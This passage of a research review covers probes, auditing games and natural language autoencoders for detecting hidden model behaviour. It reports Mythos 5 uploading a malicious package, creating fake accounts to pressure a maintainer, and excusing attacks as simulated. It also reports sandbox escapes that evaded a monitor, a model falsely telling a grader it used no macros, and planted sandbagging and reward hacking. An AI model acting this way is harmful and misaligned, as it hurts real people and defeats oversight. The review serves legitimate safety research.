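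A probe on an ordinary chat version of Llama did much worse, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning training strengthens the signal. But that model wrote short solutions instead of long chains of thought, so the models differed in the text they produced as well as in their training.

### Whether the final response will be harmful

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) compared a probe with readers of the models' written reasoning. They gave harmful requests to open models that fine-tuning for reasoning had made less likely to refuse. The written reasoning could be misleading. In one case, the model noted that a request was illegal and then gave the instructions anyway.

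The task was to predict from the chain of thought whether the model would refuse. The labels came from automatic graders that judged the final response. The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the end of the reasoning, reduced to 50 principal components. The text readers included GPT-4.1, ModernBERT (a small language model fine-tuned for the task), classifiers for harmful text, and seven graduate students in computer science.

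The probe did best, even with only 100 training examples. Students who had studied those examples did worse than students who hadn't. Interviews suggested that the first group had picked up surface cues, such as the length of the reasoning.

The next table gives results on larger datasets. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted refusals that were real) with recall (the share of refusals that the monitor predicted). A precision of 60% and a recall of 80% give an F1 of about 69. PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. Each text column gives the best score by any text monitor.

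| Model and test set | Probe, F1 | Text, F1 | Probe, PR-AUC | Text, PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-7B, SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 52.0 | 78.8 | 58.2 |
| s1.1-7B, HarmBench | 73.7 | 65.0 | 82.9 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B, StrongReject | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B, StrongReject | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, StrongReject | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
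| R1-Llama-8B, StrongReject | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

The probe has the highest F1 in every row, but a text classifier has the higher PR-AUC on the two models distilled from R1. That classifier seems to have ranked the chains of thought well but used a poor threshold, which isn't surprising because its developers trained it to recognise harmful text, not to predict refusals. A large language model fine-tuned on the same labels as the probe would be a stronger baseline. Until someone runs that comparison, the table shows that the probe predicts refusals well with little compute, but not that the text lacks the information. One reason for doubt is that probes for sandbagging and bias did worse once researchers removed the tokens that gave the behaviour away.

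Chan and colleagues also tested how early the probe could predict the model's response. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model respond, which gave them a label for each cutoff point. Probes trained on complete chains of thought predicted later responses with an F1 that rose steadily from about 50 before the reasoning began to 75–80 at its end, compared with about 27 for random guessing.

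So a probe could make a good part of the prediction from the request alone, by learning which kinds of request the model refuses more often. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may be only a correlation. They tested only refusal, in models that had received no further safety training after learning to reason.

### Which answer the model will give

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, predicted which of four options a model would finally choose, whether or not it was correct. They ran DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU-Redux, whose questions mainly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions. At each point in the reasoning, they compared three predictions:

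- **Probe:** An attention probe read the activations up to that point.
- **Forced answer:** The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately.
- **Text monitor:** Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and named the answer the model had settled on, or replied "N/A" if there wasn't one.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the text monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by subtracting the rate at which the probe's accuracy rises from the rate at which the monitor's does. If the probe's accuracy rose from 85% to 95% over the whole chain of thought and the monitor's rose from 45% to 95%, the difference would be 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. For R1, the measured difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and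 0.227 on GPQA.

The difference would be near zero even if the probe stayed 20 percentage points ahead throughout, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the text reveals everything. The comparison also somewhat understates what the monitor could do, because Gemini could probably have guessed many MMLU answers from the question, but its instructions discouraged this by offering "N/A". The gap therefore measures how late the model states its answer, even if a clever reader could have predicted it earlier.

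### Whether the model could still have changed its answer

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it weren't. In their example, R1 answers a multiple-choice question about the term "New World Order". The probe gives one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning starts. R1 then writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while that probability doesn't change.

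An early prediction from the probe isn't enough to conclude that the later reasoning was only for show, as another of their examples demonstrates. R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1's reasoning took the difference between the versions into account and corrected the answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. Stopping R1 at step 37 would have produced the wrong answer, even though the probe's high confidence suggested that R1 had finished reasoning.

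The probes were well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right. When a probe gives an answer a 90% probability, the model should therefore end up with a different answer about one time in ten. A person who is 90% sure of a sum may still check it, and the check isn't a performance, because it could turn up a mistake.

Forced answers are better evidence than the probe because they show what the model would have said without the later reasoning. If the answer almost never changes on a type of question, the later reasoning is mostly unnecessary for that type. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. The lost 3% matters more for safety monitoring than for saving tokens, because rare changes of answer may be what the monitor is meant to catch. Researchers could also test whether the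 later text can change the answer by inserting a sound objection and seeing whether the model responds to it.

The written signs of doubt were partly genuine. Boppana and colleagues compared the 215 MMLU responses in which the probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout with the other 307. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in the confident group and 4.5% in the rest. The lower rate is still too high to fit the claim in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The timing of the doubt also varied by dataset and model. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but not on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the written doubt tended to come before the shift.

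"Performative" also suggests an audience, but the evidence can be explained without one. Boppana and colleagues point out that training mostly rewards the outcome. Relevant and accurate reasoning helps a model get the right answer, but announcing a conclusion early doesn't, so training does little to encourage it.

A model's activations don't always contain its answer this early. In the study of synthetic reasoning about dilemmas, probes couldn't predict the model's decision before its reasoning began. Early answers are probably most common when the model can recall them, as with a history term.

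### Problems with long reasoning

In a long chain of thought, the relevant information may be at any of thousands of tokens. Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single tokens performed near chance at every layer and position they tried. Attention pooling solved this by giving more weight to the informative tokens, though Google DeepMind's attention probes set off too many false alarms on long inputs. Zhang and colleagues instead probed the end of each chunk, and Chan and colleagues probed the end of each sentence.

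Checking repeatedly also makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor runs a probe after each of 200 sentences, with a 1% false-positive rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Neighbouring sentences have similar activations, so the real figure would be lower, but researchers still need to set the threshold for whole chains of thought rather than single sentences.

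The same score can also mean different things at different points in the reasoning or on different problems. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the probe's probabilities were least reliable near the beginning of a chunk, and they became less reliable on harder problems. For the probe trained on school mathematics, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies rose from 0.05 on similar problems to 0.25 on competition problems. A stopping rule that works on one dataset could therefore stop too early or too late on another. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on partial chains of thought of random length, which should make the probes less dependent on position.

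The hardest problem is that the labels come from the written text. Zhang and colleagues start a new chunk where the model writes a phrase like "wait", so a silent change of approach doesn't start one. Boppana and colleagues use a language model to label backtracking in the text. A probe trained on labels like these can learn to predict what the model writes, but researchers can't use the same labels to test whether it also detects what the model doesn't write.

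Labels based on outcomes avoid this problem, because a final answer or a harmful response shows what the model did, regardless of what it wrote in its reasoning. But a hidden motive may never produce an outcome that identifies it, and the model's suspicion that it is being tested often doesn't either.

### Recognising a test

A model with evaluation awareness may write "this looks like a test", or it may not mention the test at all. Chan and colleagues cite *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) as evidence that activations encode test awareness.

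A probe for evaluation awareness that is trained on benchmark prompts labeled "test" and ordinary users' prompts labeled "real" could separate the two almost perfectly by format alone. A benchmark prompt may have lettered options or an invented company with an unusually informative inbox, while users make typing errors and paste in half-finished code. In a similar case, a classifier could detect prompt injections from text lengths and position alone.

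Matching the test prompts more closely to real ones helps, but can't remove the problem completely. If a test prompt were identical to a real one, the activations would be identical too, and no probe could tell them apart. A model can recognise a test only from cues. Researchers need to know whether the model has concluded from those cues that it is being tested, or whether the probe is combining the cues itself.

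One way to test whether a probe detects the model's conclusion or just the format would be to keep the format fixed and change a single piece of evidence about whether the situation is real. The probe's output should change if it detects the conclusion. The evidence should also differ from anything in the probe's training data, so that the probe can't pass the test by matching particular words.

Steering can show whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved in 8% of cases. This result is more useful than a probe's score because it suggests how much better the model behaves when it recognises a test. But it should still be compared with the effect of steering along unrelated directions, like the bookshelf direction in GLM-5.

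Anthropic's more recent system cards use a broader method, which cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's recognition of a test to something it chose to do. The share of transcripts that reached this level was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

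A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Such cases score between 2 and 5 on Anthropic's scale, so the 43% figure does not estimate how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test.

The system card gives little or no information about whether recognising a test makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, and this is cheema's main complaint. Anthropic accepts that Claude will sometimes recognise tests and asks it to behave the same way regardless, so the important quantity is the difference in its behaviour when it recognises a test and when it doesn't. Suppressing the recognition could help to measure that difference.

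A model's statement that it is in a test may not explain what it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

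Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model says it thought the situation was simulated. The result also suggests that if researchers train a probe for evaluation awareness using the model's own statements as labels, some of the positive examples might be cases where the model was making an excuse rather than reporting what it believed.

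### Models that write down less

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The chain of thought has been some of the best evidence available. If it becomes less informative, probes matter more, and the signs that this is happening grew much stronger during 2026.

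In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a fairly reassuring result: leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It had also found that some architecture changes and lower perplexity in the base model improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning.

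Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 is like choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Pretraining basically aims to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress may make models harder to monitor even if no developer intends this. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the correlation and asks all leading developers to publish their own figures. OpenAI cautions that unwritten reasoning and control over the text are imperfect proxies for monitorability, since a model that could hide its reasoning won't necessarily do so.

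AISI tested both abilities in December, and the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 reported the results in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested earlier managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

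AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused in 64% of its test runs overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Taylor and colleagues write in AISI's technical report that some of the properties that support monitoring are weakening faster than they expected.

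These trends have changed Anthropic's research. Its interpretability team used to work mainly on a long-term plan to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of its main projects is monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words.

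Lindsey argues that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read activations directly. His reasons include Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

That is a good reason to work on probes, but it doesn't show that existing probes can detect what the written reasoning leaves out. The probes for correctness, harm and final answers all worked on models that wrote out their reasoning at length. AISI's mathematics problems could provide a harder test. When a model answers a 40-minute problem without writing any working, researchers know whether the answer is right, and there is no written reasoning for a probe to imitate. A probe that could predict mistakes there would be using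 information unavailable to any text monitor. Testing probes for unspoken motives is more difficult, because researchers would first need cases in which they know the motive.

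## Searching for a problem nobody has described yet

Researchers built probes for correctness, harm and deception to answer questions they already had. An investigator with a new model may not know which problems to look for. The model might, for example, favour one country's interests or cheat on certain kinds of task.

It is hard to measure how well a method finds unknown flaws, because nobody knows how many it missed. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret flaw, and other teams try to find it with an agreed set of tools. The first team knows what the flaw is, so it can tell whether the others found it.

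### A planted objective

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the flawed model as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the network that rates answers during reinforcement learning.

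The model was first trained on invented documents about a fake Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide its reason for doing so. An auditor might notice a symptom, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, but to win had to find the aim that explained all the symptoms.

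*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams did so. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in this early work depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the fake study.

That dependence also affects how much credit SAEs deserve. Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues later gave the same model to AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the flawed model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text without the fake documents. The useful SAE may therefore have worked as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which anyone who has them can search directly.

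### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

Testing tools on a single planted flaw can favour the tool that best suits that flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 flawed models from Llama-3.3-70B, covering 14 behaviours. Some models flatter users, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results.

The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of installing it with two ways of training the model not to confess. They installed the behaviour using either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 invented documents that described it.

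The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tools took the model out of its usual role without reading any activations. One had the model continue a plain document, another had it write the user's next message, and a third had it continue an answer someone else had begun. When a second language model wrote varied prompts for these techniques, success rose to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. The same techniques made almost no difference when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

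SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, because the steered model often confessed to faults it didn't have and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

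Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tool. On a model that cheated at programming, the SAE showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this good clue, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A more capable investigator might have followed the clue.

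The SAE did help with a model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. But the best techniques that only prompted the model found it in 15 of 16.

An activation tool also needs the right input. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the activation tools helped find it. The SAE tool read activations from 50 general prompts, which probably did not activate the model's representations of Anthropic researchers. Having the model write user messages exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because it generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

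The poor result for SAEs is surprising because narrow fine-tuning usually makes planted flaws easy to find. However, the SAE was a public one for the original Llama, so anything that fine-tuning added may have ended up in its reconstruction error. Shone and Dunlap's comparison of neurons before and after fine-tuning avoids that problem, and it helped an auditor.

### Models that hide what they can do

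In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners made the game harder by including models that were not sandbagging. One team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the team prove that these two could do better. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the investigators.

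The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were sandbagging and wrongly flagging all three that weren't. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. They then had another 80 hours, during which they could also train the models, and got two right.

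The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, making them more effective than reading transcripts or trying prompts. But the odd habits also triggered the probes. The investigators had trouble calibrating the probes and checking their output, so they couldn't tell which positive results to trust.

Training on a single correct answer to a test question worked better than any other method. It restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement alone didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for developers who only need to know how capable a model is, not whether it was sandbagging. They warn that a password-locked model may be easier to restore than one that underperforms to protect a goal.

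They tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew the answers. SAEs showed some promise, but there was no strong evidence that using them during the game would have changed the result.

### Turning activations into sentences

An SAE gives an investigator a list of numbered features to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, gives a few sentences of text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

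- **The verbaliser** receives one activation, inserted into a fixed prompt in place of a word, and writes a description of it.
- **The reconstructor** reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

If h is the activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

This is the same reconstruction loss that an SAE uses, but the information has to pass through text instead of a sparse list of strengths.

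Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), the toy model's lying direction. The verbaliser writes "the speaker is lying", and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6). The error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. On another attempt, the verbaliser writes "the text is in French", and the reconstructor returns (0.8, −0.6), for an error of 0.2² + 1.4² = 2. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to smaller errors. The reconstructor also learns to return a vector closer to h from each description.

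Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this training, the NLAs typically explained 30–40% of the variance in activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code, using the word "therefore" to mean French, for example. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

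### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one example, the NLA described the user as a Russian speaker well before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they looked. Training a probe would have required someone to think of the concept "secretly Russian user" beforehand, which nobody would have done.

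In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate attribution method supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. Their interpretation is plausible, but the attribution evidence supports only the claim that the model worked out 491 before using the calculator.

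NLAs also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than it said it did. In a separate audit, Claude Mythos Preview used macros after being told not to, then added a line to its program claiming that it had used none. The NLA's output described the line as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing about misleading one.

Researchers can test a description by editing it. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

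The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the steering probably changed how the model represented the reward instead of just making a word more likely. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Fluent descriptions can be false

NLA descriptions often contain made-up details. For a couplet about a carrot, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. False claims didn't become rarer as training continued.

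NLA claims about broad themes were more often true than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA might correctly identify the dynasty but name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more often true than claims that appeared once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read NLA output for repeated themes.

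They could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Auditors most want claims about what the model believes or intends, which can't be checked in this way. Because the verbaliser is itself a language model, it could also draw its own conclusions from an activation and describe something that the original model never represented. A linear probe is much less able to do this.

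NLAs also take a lot of compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so running one on every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. For long transcripts, investigators have to choose which parts to read with the NLA.

### Back to the planted objective

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the model that tried to please its reward model. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include the fake Oxford study, then gave them to an AI agent. Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden aim 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

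When the agent succeeded, it typically got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer and read a description such as "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The SAE didn't reliably help the agent under any condition.

A rise from under 3% to 12–15% is a real improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also trained both tools at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias, whereas someone studying an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The choice matters because the output of NLAs trained at a later layer included individual biases but not the aim behind them.

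NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but made no difference for agents that could search only the pretraining text. The agents limited to pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost at once. They did better than the agents with all the data, which tended to assume the problem came from later training and looked there first.

### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation

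Anthropic also used NLAs to investigate real incidents, which had no planted answer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases where Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model described the internet as a simulation throughout its chain of thought. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the chain of thought, the monitor accepted this explanation and missed the attack.

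In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that it relied too heavily on what the models said. The internal readings were meant to test whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation.

Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the NLA described something as real although the surrounding text did not. A simpler tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "probably" scored highly on this measure at 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

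Anthropic fairly calls this weak evidence. One NLA description mentioned "a real Stripe Checkout page" while the model was filling in a payment form. The word "real" could reflect a belief that the page was on the real internet, or only that it looked like Stripe's usual page. The 19% would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often NLAs describe things as real when there is no question of whether they are.

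The NLA also found signs of rationalisation in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 told investigators that its actions were harmless. The NLA's descriptions included "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that its targets were simulated, so the NLA may only have summarised that argument.

An unreleased research model from another of the incidents provided a control. The NLA found stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers where that model carried on, and no reliable sign in answers where it stopped. This doesn't rule out the innocent reading that the NLA was summarising a justification written in the answer, since only the answers that argue for carrying on contain one.

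Behavioural experiments gave stronger evidence. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement at only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the upload. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still tried to act outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told plainly that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

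These experiments show that the model's reasoning was biased and that doubts about the simulation barely restrained it. The internal readings hint that the model also had doubts it didn't write down. Anthropic says it trusts these readings less than the model's chain of thought and answers to questions, because researchers have less experience interpreting internal readings.

Behavioural evidence was also central when Järviniemi and colleagues investigated the separate incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi and colleagues found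 invalid justifications similar to Mythos 5's in models from other companies, though less prominently.

### Understanding first or checking later

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a forum post, argues that simple tools only postpone the work of understanding a model until someone has to check whether the tool works. Researchers can train a deception probe in an afternoon without knowing how a model deceives. But to validate the probe, they need examples that are definitely deceptive, and identifying those may require that knowledge.

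Besides the familiar problems with prompted lies and model organisms, the post notes that researchers need to know how high harmless models score, and those scores may depend on how the models were trained. The investigators in the sandbagging game ran into this problem when harmless habits triggered their probes.

The argument is weaker where the model's output is enough to judge by. The post accepts probes for detecting jailbreaks, because people can read a request and its answer and decide whether the probe was right. It also allows that extensive behavioural tests may be good enough for deception.

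An account of a model's mechanism can also be wrong, so researchers using a deeper method would still have to test the account's predictions. In practice, some claims are easier to check than others. The NLA's output about Russian speakers could have been made up, but it led researchers to faulty training examples that they could read. Its output about Mythos 5 privately doubting the simulation led to no such record, and months after the incident the best evidence was still how the model behaved when investigators changed its input.
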